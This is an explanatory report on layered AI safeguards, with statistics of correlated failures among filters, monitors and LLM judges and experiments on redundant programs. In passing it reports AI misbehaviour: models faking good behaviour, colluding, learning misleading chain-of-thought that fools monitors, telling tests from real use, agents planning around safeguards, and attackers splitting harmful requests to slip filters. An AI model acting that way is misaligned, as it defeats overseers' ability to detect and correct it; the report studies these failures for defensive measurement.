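# Evidence for Finding Failures in Layered AI Safeguards

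## Layered safeguards and how they stop working together

AI developers rarely rely on a single safeguard. A company that runs a chatbot may train the model to refuse dangerous requests, pass its answers through a separate filter, and have staff close the accounts of people who misuse it. Governments set rules for the company, and laboratories, banks and hospitals have their own defences. Safety engineers call this arrangement defence in depth. Several safeguards stand between a hazard and the people it could hurt, so harm occurs only if all of them fail. Each safeguard is a layer, whether it is software, a working procedure or a public institution.

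Layered safeguards protect people only while the layers work and do not all fail on the same occasions. Either condition can lapse without anyone noticing. If three of four layers have stopped working but the last one still holds, no accident happens, and the system looks as safe as before to most observers. Waiting for an accident is therefore a poor way to learn what state the layers are in.

### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese model

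Defence in depth came to AI from older industries. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes its use in nuclear reactor safety and computer security, and lists similar approaches with other names, such as the "web of prevention" in biosecurity. In all these fields, failure has serious consequences, the technology is complicated to design and run, and people are unsure which threats will arise. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) contrasts the layered approach with a "unitary model", in which developers look for one extremely dependable safety technique. The paper favours layers because no known technique is dependable enough by itself. This argument is sound, but it depends on each technique being fallible, so anyone who accepts it also has reason to ask how each one fails.

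The best-known picture of layered safeguards comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. In *Human error*, an article for doctors, Reason (2000) compared each layer to a slice of Swiss cheese. Some layers are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, and others depend on people or procedures. Every slice has holes, but unlike the holes in real cheese, these keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no damage. Harm comes when the holes in many slices line up for a moment and a hazard passes through all of them.

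Reason traced the holes to two sources, active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are slips, mistakes and rule violations by people working directly with the system, and they usually affect the defences only briefly. At Chernobyl, for example, operators broke plant procedures and switched off one safety system after another. Latent conditions result from decisions by designers, builders and managers, and can lie dormant for years. Examples include too few staff, a procedure that nobody can follow in practice, and an alarm that nobody trusts. Latent conditions are the more promising target for anyone looking for evidence, because people can find and correct them before an accident, whereas the exact form of an active failure is hard to foresee. Finding them depends on people reporting what goes wrong, including near misses (events in which some layers failed and a remaining layer,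 or luck, prevented harm). Reason held that the Soviet Union's complete lack of a reporting culture contributed crucially to the Chernobyl disaster.

*The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* points out that the metaphor draws attention to randomness rather than deliberate action. Reason did not think accidents were purely random, and wrote that mishaps tend to fall into recurrent patterns, but the metaphor includes no one searching for holes. This limit matters a good deal for AI, because a person trying to get bomb-making instructions out of a chatbot will try one wording after another until something gets through. The holes then line up far more often than chance would suggest.

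### The layers around a general-purpose AI system

General-purpose AI systems can do many kinds of task, from writing text to operating a computer. The main international review of their risks is the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A supplement to it, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), groups the safeguards into four broad layers. Developers first shape the model in training, then add filters and similar controls when they build it into a product, then monitor how people use it. The fourth layer is society's ability to resist harm and recover from it. The review's second full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail and reports weaknesses in every part of the arrangement.

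| Layer | What it does | A known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Data curation | Developers remove dangerous material from the data a model learns from | The datasets are huge, and the filtering makes errors |
| Refusal training | Developers train the model to decline harmful requests, partly by showing it attacks | Attackers keep finding new methods that work |
| Content filters | Separate programs screen requests and answers | Some attacks get past them |
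| Sandboxing | Operators confine a system to a restricted environment | Some useful tasks need access to the outside world |
| Monitoring | Programs look for signs of trouble in a system's written reasoning, its internal computations or its users' behaviour | Some forms of misuse are hard to detect |
| Human oversight | People approve or override decisions | People trust automated systems too readily, and they are slow |
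| Company procedures and regulation | Companies set conditions for release, and some laws require reports of serious incidents | Most measures are voluntary, and the laws are recent |
| Public defences | Governments and others protect infrastructure and control dangerous materials | Few people have evaluated whether such measures work |

The public defences may lie outside software. A person who has extracted instructions for a biological weapon from a model still has to obtain the reagents, and suppliers can refuse to sell them. Bengio and colleagues compare the layers to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which are each imperfect but together substantially reduce the risk of infectious disease. They add that defence in depth mainly suits accidents, malfunctions and malicious use. It may do less about systemic risks, such as disruption of the labour market.

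### A coding agent with four safeguards

A small invented case makes the vocabulary easier to follow. A company uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little human supervision, to write and test software. Four layers guard it:

- refusal training, which the model's developer has used to make the agent decline harmful tasks;
- a restricted test environment, with no internet connection and no real passwords;
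- an automatic check, which reads each command before it runs and blocks the ones it classes as dangerous;
- a log monitor, which scans the record of what the agent has done and sends alerts to human responders, who can shut the agent down.

A layer's miss rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through. If testers give the automatic check 200 harmful commands and it lets 10 run, its miss rate is 10/200, or 5%. A layer's false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it blocks or flags. If the check stops 500 of 100,000 harmless commands, its false alarm rate is 0.5%.

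Even a false alarm rate of half a percent blocks many harmless commands when the agent is busy. Suppose the agent issues a million commands a day, 100 of them harmful. The check stops 95 of the harmful commands, lets 5 through, and blocks about 5,000 harmless ones, so only about one in 54 blocked commands is harmful. Programmers who lose thousands of commands a day to the check will press for a looser setting. The log monitor can have the same problem if responders see mostly harmless alerts and begin to skim them. Because false alarms can increase the number of misses, a company that reports only its false alarm rate or only its miss rate leaves out information needed to judge the safeguard.

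Time to detection is the time between a harmful action and its recognition by someone who can respond. If the agent copies a password file at 14:00, the log monitor raises an alert at 14:10 and a responder reads it at 14:55, the time to detection is 55 minutes. Whether that is soon enough depends on how fast the damage spreads. If an agent can finish the harm in five minutes, even a monitor with a miss rate of zero is little use when the response comes 55 minutes later.

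The overall failure rate of a layered system is its joint miss rate, the share of harmful cases that every layer lets through. Estimating it by multiplying the layers' separate miss rates assumes that the layers fail independently, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains. Real layers may show correlated failure, which means that they miss the same cases more often than they would by chance.

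All these rates need a denominator, the number of uses or attempts from which the failures came. Testers know this number because they planted the 200 harmful commands themselves, but in daily use nobody knows how many harmful commands there were, because the ones that every layer missed triggered no alert.

### Failing layers and misaligned layers

A layer is failing if it misses more of what it is meant to stop than its users believe. If the company knows that its automatic check misses 30% of harmful commands and has planned the other layers around that figure, the check is weak but not failing in this sense. Refusal training can fail this way. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which chatbots were more likely to take harmful actions when users wrote in languages that were rare in the training data. A developer who has measured refusals only in English and assumes the result holds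 for Swahili may have a failing layer.

Misaligned layers are layers that no longer cover each other's gaps, even if each still works as designed. Suppose the coding agent used to take several hours on a typical task, so responders with a detection time of 55 minutes could usually stop what the automatic check had missed. The company then installs a faster model that finishes the same task in ten minutes. The check still misses 5%, the log monitor flags what it flagged before, and the staff read alerts as promptly as ever. Each layer would still pass a test against its own specification, but the responders can no longer be relied on to stop what the check misses.

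AI researchers mostly use "misaligned" to describe an AI system that pursues goals in conflict with what people intended. Applied to layers, the word describes only how safeguards fit together, regardless of any model's goals. Layers can therefore become misaligned even around a perfectly obedient system.

Finding a failing layer requires different evidence from finding misaligned layers. A good test of the automatic check alone can expose a rise in its miss rate. Finding the gap that the faster model opened requires testing several layers together, or at least having a written record of what must be true of the other layers for each one to work.

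### Three routes to misalignment

Layers stop compensating for each other's failures in three main ways: a single cause makes several layers fail, one layer relies on an assumption about another that is no longer true, or the threat changes.

A common cause is a single fault or condition that weakens several layers at once. In the coding example, the automatic check might itself be a language model from the same family as the agent. Text that tricks the agent into a harmful command could then trick the check into approving it. Buying the check from another supplier only partly reduces this risk. Bengio and colleagues note that a small number of models now underpin applications in many sectors, and that even separately developed models may share vulnerabilities because they seem to process information in similar ways. Research described in their 2025 supplement also found that as few as 250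 malicious documents in a model's training data can cause undesired outputs in response to particular prompts. If the agent and the check had both learned from the same malicious documents, both could have the same hidden flaw. A common cause can also be organizational, such as a budget cut that halves the number of responders and postpones the next test of the check.

Stale assumptions are a more ordinary problem. The designers of the automatic check may have left out network commands because the test environment had no network. A year later, another team opens a connection so that the agent can download software packages. Nobody tells the people who maintain the check, and commands that were once harmless can now send data out of the company. Monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes out before an answer, can fail in a similar way. These monitors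 rely on the assumption that the text reflects how the model reaches its decisions. According to Bengio and colleagues, models trained to produce harmless-looking reasoning can learn misleading behaviour instead. A developer who trains a model this way to improve one layer may therefore stop another from detecting misbehaviour.

The threat can also change while the layers stay the same. Attackers have learned to split a harmful job into innocent-looking parts, asking in one conversation where a car's ignition switch is and in another which wires have to touch. A filter that checks each answer separately may correctly allow both. Bengio and colleagues also describe a study that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks from a crowd of participants, and report that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts could still get past safeguards about half the time in 2025. The success rate had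 been falling, so the defences were improving, but attackers were adapting too.

With AI agents, the threats to layered safeguards include the agent itself. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, raised this problem in September 2026. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel leaves open whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand them and plan around them. This concern has some practical basis. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the panel's finding that the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, exposed failures in several layers at once.

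Many of these changes are gradual. Drift is a slow change in a layer, the system it protects or the threat, and it makes earlier test results outdated.

### Missing evidence and the evidence dilemma

Real numbers for the coding agent would be hard to find. Bengio and colleagues find that evidence on how well safeguards and other risk management practices work in real use remains limited. Part of the reason is that test results before release do not reliably predict what happens afterwards, a problem they call the evaluation gap. In one study they cite, language models adjusted by researchers to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of more reliable models. Models also now distinguish tests from real use more often, which casts doubt on good test results in particular.

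The shortage of evidence extends to safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. In mature safety-critical industries, a system often has to meet a numerical reliability threshold, but computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances for AI.

For most risks, there is also little systematic information on how often AI causes harm or how serious the harm is, according to Bengio and colleagues. The European Union and California have introduced requirements to report serious incidents, but too recently for anyone to judge their effect. Even with complete reporting, incident counts are lagging indicators, which measure failures that have already happened. Leading indicators describe the condition of a layer before anything goes wrong. For the log monitor, a leading indicator could be the share of alerts that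 responders read within an hour. A company can collect that figure every day, but outsiders will see it only if the company chooses to publish it or has to.

The third shortage is access. Developers know what data they trained a model on, which safety problems came up during development and how the model did in internal tests, but they keep much of this private. Some of the secrecy has good reasons, including security and the protection of intellectual property, but it leaves outside researchers and officials to judge safeguards from partial information. Bengio and colleagues report that developers vary widely in how much they disclose. Openness from one company would not be enough, because no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern, as the UN panel notes on its page for *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

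Governments meanwhile have to make decisions in what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about risks and remedies arrives slowly. Policymakers who act early may impose measures that are ineffective or harmful, and that may be hard to undo. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the UN panel's preliminary report of July 2026 describes the same difficulty, that governments need scientific evidence to manage AI well but clear evidence may arrive too late to use.

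It is harder for governments to decide whether to act early on layered safeguards than on a hazard that doesn't change, because models and attacks keep changing. A thorough study of four layers that takes two years may describe a model that its developer has already replaced and attacks that few people still use.

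## What the arithmetic of layers requires us to measure

Researchers normally test safeguards one at a time, as Alotaibi and Ahmed note in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026). This usually produces a separate miss rate for each layer. People who depend on the layers need the joint miss rate, the share of cases that every layer misses, and the separate rates don't determine it. Simple arithmetic shows what the separate rates leave out and how many test cases it would take to measure it.

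### The joint miss rate of two layers

Suppose testers give the same 1,000 harmful commands to both the automatic check and the log monitor from the coding example, and each misses 100, a miss rate of 10%. The number of commands that get past both depends on whether the check and the monitor missed the same 100.

To turn this into a formula, score each command 1 if a layer misses it and 0 if the layer catches it. Multiplying the two layers' scores gives 1 only when both miss, so the average of these products is the joint miss rate. A standard result in statistics says that the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far the two scores rise and fall together. The covariance is the correlation r multiplied by the two standard deviations, and a score of 0 or 1 with average p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). For layers with miss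 rates p₁ and p₂, this gives:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If r is 0, the second term disappears and the joint miss rate is 10% × 10%, or 1%. If r is 0.4, the second term adds 0.4 × 0.09, and the joint miss rate is 4.6%. A correlation of that size is realistic. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured a median of 0.43 between pairs of language models that screened an agent's actions.

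| Result for 1,000 harmful commands | r = 0 | r = 0.4 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both layers catch it | 810 | 846 | 900 |
| Only the check catches it | 90 | 54 | 0 |
| Only the monitor catches it | 90 | 54 | 0 |
| Both layers miss it | 10 | 46 | 100 |

The check and the monitor each have a 10% miss rate in every column, which is compatible with anywhere from 0 to 100 joint misses. There would be none if the monitor caught everything the check missed. At r = 0.4, the monitor is still worth having because it cuts the misses from 100 to 46, but a company that multiplied the two rates would expect only 10.

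Correlation between layers' misses matters more as the layers get better. Two layers that each miss 1% of cases would both miss 1 case in 10,000 if their misses were independent, but about 41 in 10,000 if they were correlated at r = 0.4.

The correlation r can reach 1 only if both layers have the same miss rate. For layers that miss 10% and 1%, the highest possible value is about 0.30, which occurs when every case the better layer misses also gets past the worse one. So a correlation of 0.3 may mean modest overlap for one pair of layers and total overlap for another. With three or more layers, the pairwise correlations are not enough to determine the joint miss rate.

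Alotaibi and Ahmed add that the formula holds only when both layers receive the same input. In practice they often don't, because an attacker may reword a request to suit each layer, and a layer that edits a request changes what the next one receives. Testing each layer separately with prompts made for it shows which kinds of harm can get past that layer, but the formula doesn't apply to those results. In the coding example, a command that the check blocks never runs, so testers can't see whether the log monitor would have flagged it. Testers therefore have to record every layer's verdict on every case, including cases that another layer has already stopped, and then test the assembled system.

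### Common causes and the beta factor

Engineers have long known that separate components can fail for the same reason. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

The standard way to account for common causes of failure is the beta factor, which Yang describes as the conditional probability that a common cause also disables the other channels. In the simplest version, engineers split each layer's failure rate p into a shared part, βp, and an independent part, (1 − β)p. Two similar layers then fail together at a rate of roughly βp + ((1 − β)p)². With a miss rate of 10% and a beta factor of 0.4, they fail together about 4.4% of the time.

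When layers are very reliable, shared causes account for almost all of their joint failures. Suppose two layers each fail once in 1,000 cases and β is 0.1. They would fail together about once in 10,000 cases, compared with once in a million if they were independent. Removing faults that affect only one layer would hardly change the joint failure rate. The method assumes that β is known and will stay the same. The nuclear industry estimates β from databases of past failures, which helps only as long as future failures resemble the recorded ones.

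### Cases that are hard for every layer

Layers can also fail together when they share no component and no single event causes the failures. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 harmful commands are so obvious that neither layer misses them. The other 200 are confusingly written, and each layer independently misses half of them. Each layer still misses 100 commands, or 10%. But both layers miss a quarter of the confusing ones, or 50 commands, so the joint miss rate is 5% instead of 1%.

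Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the general rule. They imagined a population of programmers who all write a program to the same specification, and defined an input's difficulty as the share of these programs that would fail on it. For two programs drawn at random from the population, the probability that both fail equals the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty. In the coding example, this is 1% plus 4%, which gives the 5% again. Two programs fail independently only if every input that comes up is equally hard, which is true of few real tasks.

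The model assumes that the programs are a random sample and that the inputs are drawn independently from a fixed pattern of use. Attackers do not follow a fixed pattern, and they deliberately look for the hard cases.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later extended the model to programs developed in different ways. Each method of development then has its own pattern of difficulty, and the joint miss rate depends on whether the two patterns coincide. If the commands that are hard for the check are easy for the monitor, and vice versa, the joint miss rate can fall below 1%. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* that deliberately different versions of software can do better together than versions that fail independently, though they may also do worse. Because a layer's overall score doesn't show which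 commands are hard for it, a developer choosing a second layer should also find out which ones are, and whether the same ones are hard for the first layer.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of independence in 1986. Some engineers had hoped to make software more reliable through N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a vote among the versions decides the output. That hope rested on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

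Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to read simulated radar data, evaluate 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers had removed ambiguities from the specification after an earlier study, and they told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each version so that a common test would not filter out shared faults. The researchers then ran every version on the same million random cases and compared its output with that of a carefully checked reference program.

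Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Yet two or more failed together on 1,255 cases. If failures had been independent, that number would have been about 127, roughly a tenth as many, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two of the cases, eight programs failed at once. The statistical test gave a z value of 100.51, and any value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

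A preliminary analysis found that every common fault involved programs from both universities, so a shared education does not easily explain the result. The faults came from the problem itself. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in more than one order. That mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did.

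The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory of independence predicted, not that it was useless. Some supporters of the technique attacked the study, and the two researchers replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had described their work inaccurately. In later research cited by Almeida and colleagues, better training, stable specifications and cleaner working methods greatly reduced the number of joint failures.

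*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from several developers, using the original specification. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the entry test. On a million cases, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if they failed independently. Many programs in different programming languages made the same geometrical mistake of computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

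A vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst trio failed 419 times. Voting could remove a mistake that only one program made, but not one that two of the three shared.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among three or five programs achieved less than half of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently, and less than 30% of it when all the programs came from one model. Using models from different developers therefore seems to help, but it doesn't make their failures independent.

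None of these programs was a safeguard, and nobody was attacking them, so the experiments cannot supply a value of r for a content filter and a log monitor. They do show that having different authors is weak evidence that two programs will fail separately.

Routine testing may make the problem worse. Knight and Leveson suggested that testing tends to remove the faults peculiar to one program and leave the shared ones. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines the trade-off, in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions more alike. Similarly, if a developer improves every layer of an AI system's safeguards against the same list of known attacks, all the layers may end up missing the attacks that aren't on the list.

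### Shared weaknesses in alignment techniques

Some safeguards are too new for anyone to have measured how they fail together, and researchers can only reason about what might defeat them. Leonard Dung and Florian Mai did this in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. They compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer;
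- reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which another model does the judging, following written principles;
- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model;
- debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge;
- representation engineering, in which researchers find and alter the internal activity that corresponds to concepts such as honesty;
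- Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict but not act;
- iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems, and then trains stronger systems on the results.

For each technique they asked whether seven conditions could make it fail.

| Condition | Techniques judged vulnerable | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the extra cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
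| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad task makes a model behave badly in general | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
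| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Models carry the wrong lessons from safety training into new situations | All except Scientist AI | |

The two feedback methods and weak-to-strong generalisation are cheap and fit current ways of training models, but they share almost all their weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering share fewer, since only the last condition clearly threatens both. Dung and Mai conclude that research money should often go to a technique with unusual weaknesses, even if it fails more often than a familiar one. This follows from the formula for the joint miss rate, because lowering r may reduce that rate more than lowering p.

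This sort of analysis can point testers to likely common causes of failure before an accident happens, but it cannot estimate r. A technique counts as vulnerable if a condition gives it a non-negligible chance of failing, which could mean 1% or 90%, and the table does not show how often each condition will arise. Two techniques with the same entries might therefore rarely fail together. The ratings also depend on judgement. Dung and Mai rate iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception or collusion in their table, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. They call the work exploratory and leave out monitoring and outside controls, which may have quite different weaknesses.

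### How much a clean test record proves

Measuring failure rates takes many cases, even for a single layer. Suppose testers run 3,000 harmful commands through the complete set of layers and none gets through. The true joint miss rate, p, could still be above zero. Under the binomial model that Butler and Finelli (1991) use in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% with n = 3,000 gives p = 0.0998%, so the testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%, or one in 1,000. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately the same limit.

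By the same calculation, passing the 200 entry tests in Knight and Leveson's experiment puts an upper limit of about 1.5% on a program's failure rate. The worst of the 27 programs later failed on just under 1% of the million cases, so it is unsurprising that it passed the entry tests.

The limit holds only if the trials are independent, the failure rate stays constant, the testers recognise every failure and the trials resemble real use. The last condition is the hardest to meet for AI safeguards. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, stress that a program's reliability is always relative to a particular environment, and that test results from one environment do not predict reliability in another. A developer who tests three thousand variations on one attack learns little about a different attack. A person who finds a wording that works can also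 use it again, so a miss rate of one in 1,000 across test cases may become a success rate close to 100% for that person.

### Detecting drift

Finding out whether a layer has become worse takes a comparison between two periods. Imagine that the automatic check used to miss 1% of harmful commands and now misses 2%. The harm it lets through has doubled, but the misses are so rare that luck can hide the change. For a comparison of two separate samples, the number of harmful cases needed in each period is roughly:

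n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 comes from two common choices, an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size (80% power) and a 5% chance of reporting a change in either direction when there has been none. With rates of 1% and 2%, n is about 2,300, so the testers would expect 23 misses in the first period and 46 in the second. To detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, they would need about 23,500 cases in each period.

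The coding agent issued about 100 harmful commands a day. Even if someone could identify them all, collecting 2,300 would take more than three weeks, and the comparison needs two such periods.

Planted test cases are faster, and the testers can run the same cases in both periods. This usually takes fewer cases, because differences between them no longer add noise to the comparison. A fixed set works well for detecting changes to the check's settings, but it won't reveal that attackers have changed their methods. The testers need fresh cases for that, and then they have to decide whether a higher miss rate means a weaker layer or harder cases. The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, so a burst of near-identical commands from one faulty task should not count as hundreds of separate observations.

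### Estimating what every layer missed

We can still estimate how many harmful cases no layer reported, using a method called capture-recapture. Ecologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose the automatic check flags 60 harmful commands in a month and the log monitor flags 40, with 20 commands on both lists. The check found half of the commands the monitor found. If it also found half of all the harmful commands, the total is 120. The general formula is the first count times the second, divided by the overlap: 60 × 40 / 20 = 120. The two layers together found 80 different commands, so an estimated 40 escaped both. Because the overlap is so small, chance alone makes this estimate rough, and the total could plausibly be anywhere from 90 to 150.

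The calculation assumes that the two layers detect commands independently, so it underestimates the total when they share blind spots. Suppose the true total was 200 and the check found 30% of them. If the layers were independent, the check would also have caught about 12 of the monitor's 40. But both layers are good at spotting the same obvious commands, so the overlap is 20, and the formula still estimates a total of 120. Together the layers caught 80, so the company believes that 40 commands escaped, when 120 did.

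Positive correlation between two layers makes them weak as a pair, and it also makes the estimate of what they missed too low. A third detector that works differently can help expose the correlation, but a command that no detector could notice won't appear in any of the lists. When detectors probably share blind spots, it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum.

The method also requires both detectors to run on the same commands, so the check would have to record its verdicts without blocking anything, at least in a test environment. Someone must confirm that the flagged commands were harmful, because false alarms that appear on only one list inflate the total. The records must also show when two alerts concern the same command.

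### Why rare catastrophes escape direct measurement

For the worst outcomes, a limit of one in 1,000 is far too high. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed. Running 10,000 copies side by side would cut the wait to 114 years, but one failure is still too few for a sound estimate.

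Multiplying the failure rates of separately tested components gives a reliable estimate only if the components fail independently. Butler and Finelli worked through an example with three versions of a program, each of which runs once a second and fails once in a million executions. The system fails if two versions fail together. If the versions fail independently, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, the chance could be anything from zero to about one in 100.

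A moderate amount of testing cannot justify the assumption of independence either. In another of their examples, each version fails about once in 100,000 hours, and joint failures happen once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably produce no joint failure. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would overestimate the system's reliability several hundredfold. Experiments can refute independence when joint failures are common enough to see, as Knight and Leveson's were, but they cannot confirm it for systems that must be extremely reliable.

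Unlike aircraft engineers, AI developers can run millions of automated trials cheaply. Three million trials with no failures would bring the limit down to one in a million, but that limit would apply only to the kinds of cases the developer thought to generate. A catastrophe may depend on a skilled attacker, an unusual setting and several neglected layers at the same time, and nobody knows how often to include that combination in a test. Anyone who quotes a one in a billion chance of catastrophe for a layered AI system is relying on assumptions about how its layers fail together, because no feasible number of trials could have measured a chance that small.

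## Controlled tests of safeguards, alone and combined

The safeguards around today's AI systems fail often enough for a few hundred test cases to show how much their failures overlap. A one in a billion chance of failure would be too small to measure. Two papers from 2026 report such measurements. One compares several checks on the same list of agent actions, with nobody trying to fool them. The other reports attacks on seven safeguards around a small language model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, instead has its experts try to defeat all the safeguards around a commercial model at once and records how long it takes.

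### One rule layer and four AI judges

Yang tested five layers like the automatic check in the coding example. One was a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in the text of an agent's proposed action. The other four were language models used as judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. All five assessed the same 1,119 actions. The correct response was to block 560 of them, allow 379 and give a warning about the other 180, which Yang left out of the error counts.

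The rule layer missed 13.4% of the 560 harmful actions, and Opus missed 10.5%. If they failed independently, both would miss about 1.4% of the actions, which is close to the 1.3% (7 actions) that both did miss. The two judges, Opus and Haiku, missed the same actions far more often. Haiku also missed 10.5%, so both judges would miss about 1.1% if they failed independently, but they both missed 5.2% (29 actions).

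To compare such pairs, Yang converts the joint miss rate into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of fully independent layers that would produce the same joint miss rate, if each of them had the average miss rate of the real ones. The average here is the geometric mean, g, which for two layers is √(p₁p₂). The formula is:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

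For Haiku and Opus this gives ln(0.0518) / ln(0.1054), or 1.32, so the two judges together give about as much protection as one and a third independent judges. The rule layer and Opus score 2.06, just above 2, because slightly fewer actions got past both layers than would have if the layers were independent.

The lowest possible score is 1 only if the layers have equal miss rates. Suppose one layer misses half of all cases, another misses 5%, and the first misses everything the second misses. The first layer then adds no protection, yet the pair scores 1.62. Yang therefore gives each pair's lowest possible score next to its actual score.

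Any two of the four judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 layers on Yang's stricter way of counting misses, and all four together were equivalent to 1.65. The rule layer with one judge was equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1. Using judges from different suppliers hardly helped. Yang ran a fifth judge, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on two of the three collections of test actions, and its pairings with the other judges were equivalent to 1.26 to 1.34 layers. This fits the experiments on computer-written programs, where models from different developers still made many of the same mistakes.

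Yang detected no correlation between the rule layer and the judges, but that is not enough to call them independent. Yang had set a standard for concluding independence before collecting most of the judges' verdicts, and none of the four pairs met it. Three of the pairs had too few misses to meet it, whatever the result.

The test actions may also have made the rule layer look more effective than it is. Yang had developed the rule layer, and all three collections of test actions came from the same project. Two had been used to tune or patch the rules, and on these the rule layer missed about 6% of harmful actions. On the third, which covered cloud computing and other areas the rules did not target, it missed 52.9%. Yang then tested 558 risky pieces of code collected by another team. Every layer missed most of them, and the rule layer's failures were only about halfway between total overlap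 with the judges' failures and independence from them.

### What a new layer adds

Yang also asked which layer a company with three judges should add next. For each of the four possible groups of three, Yang counted the harmful actions that all three judges missed but an added layer would have caught. Across the four groups, the rule layer caught 86 and a fourth judge caught 22, although their miss rates when used alone were almost the same, at 13.9% and 13.3%.

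Making a layer more accurate did not necessarily help either. An extra pack of rules for cloud computing cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the layer still caught 86 harmful actions that the judges missed, the same number as before. Nearly all of the improvement occurred on the cloud computing collection, where all four judges had already caught every harmful action that the new rules caught. A crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 85.7% of harmful actions, still caught 9 that a group of judges missed.

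One rule pack is enough to show that a lower miss rate does not guarantee a safer system, but not that extra rules are usually wasted. A developer choosing a new layer should first collect the cases that all the existing layers miss and test the candidate on those. This is harder when the existing layers are good, because they leave few cases to test on. The groups of judges that included GPT-5.5 each let through only 19 to 25 harmful actions, so a difference of two or three catches between candidates could easily be luck.

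### Referrals to a human

The layers could also refer an action to a human reviewer. GPT-5.5 did this for 47 of the 560 harmful actions, the other judges for between 2 and 17, and the rule layer for 3. A referral stops the harm if a reviewer is available, reads it in time and makes the right decision. The experiment had no reviewer, so Yang scored every result twice, once counting referrals as catches and once counting them as misses.

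| Result | Referrals count as catches | Referrals count as misses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Correlation between its misses and another judge's | 0.15 to 0.25 | At least 0.33 |
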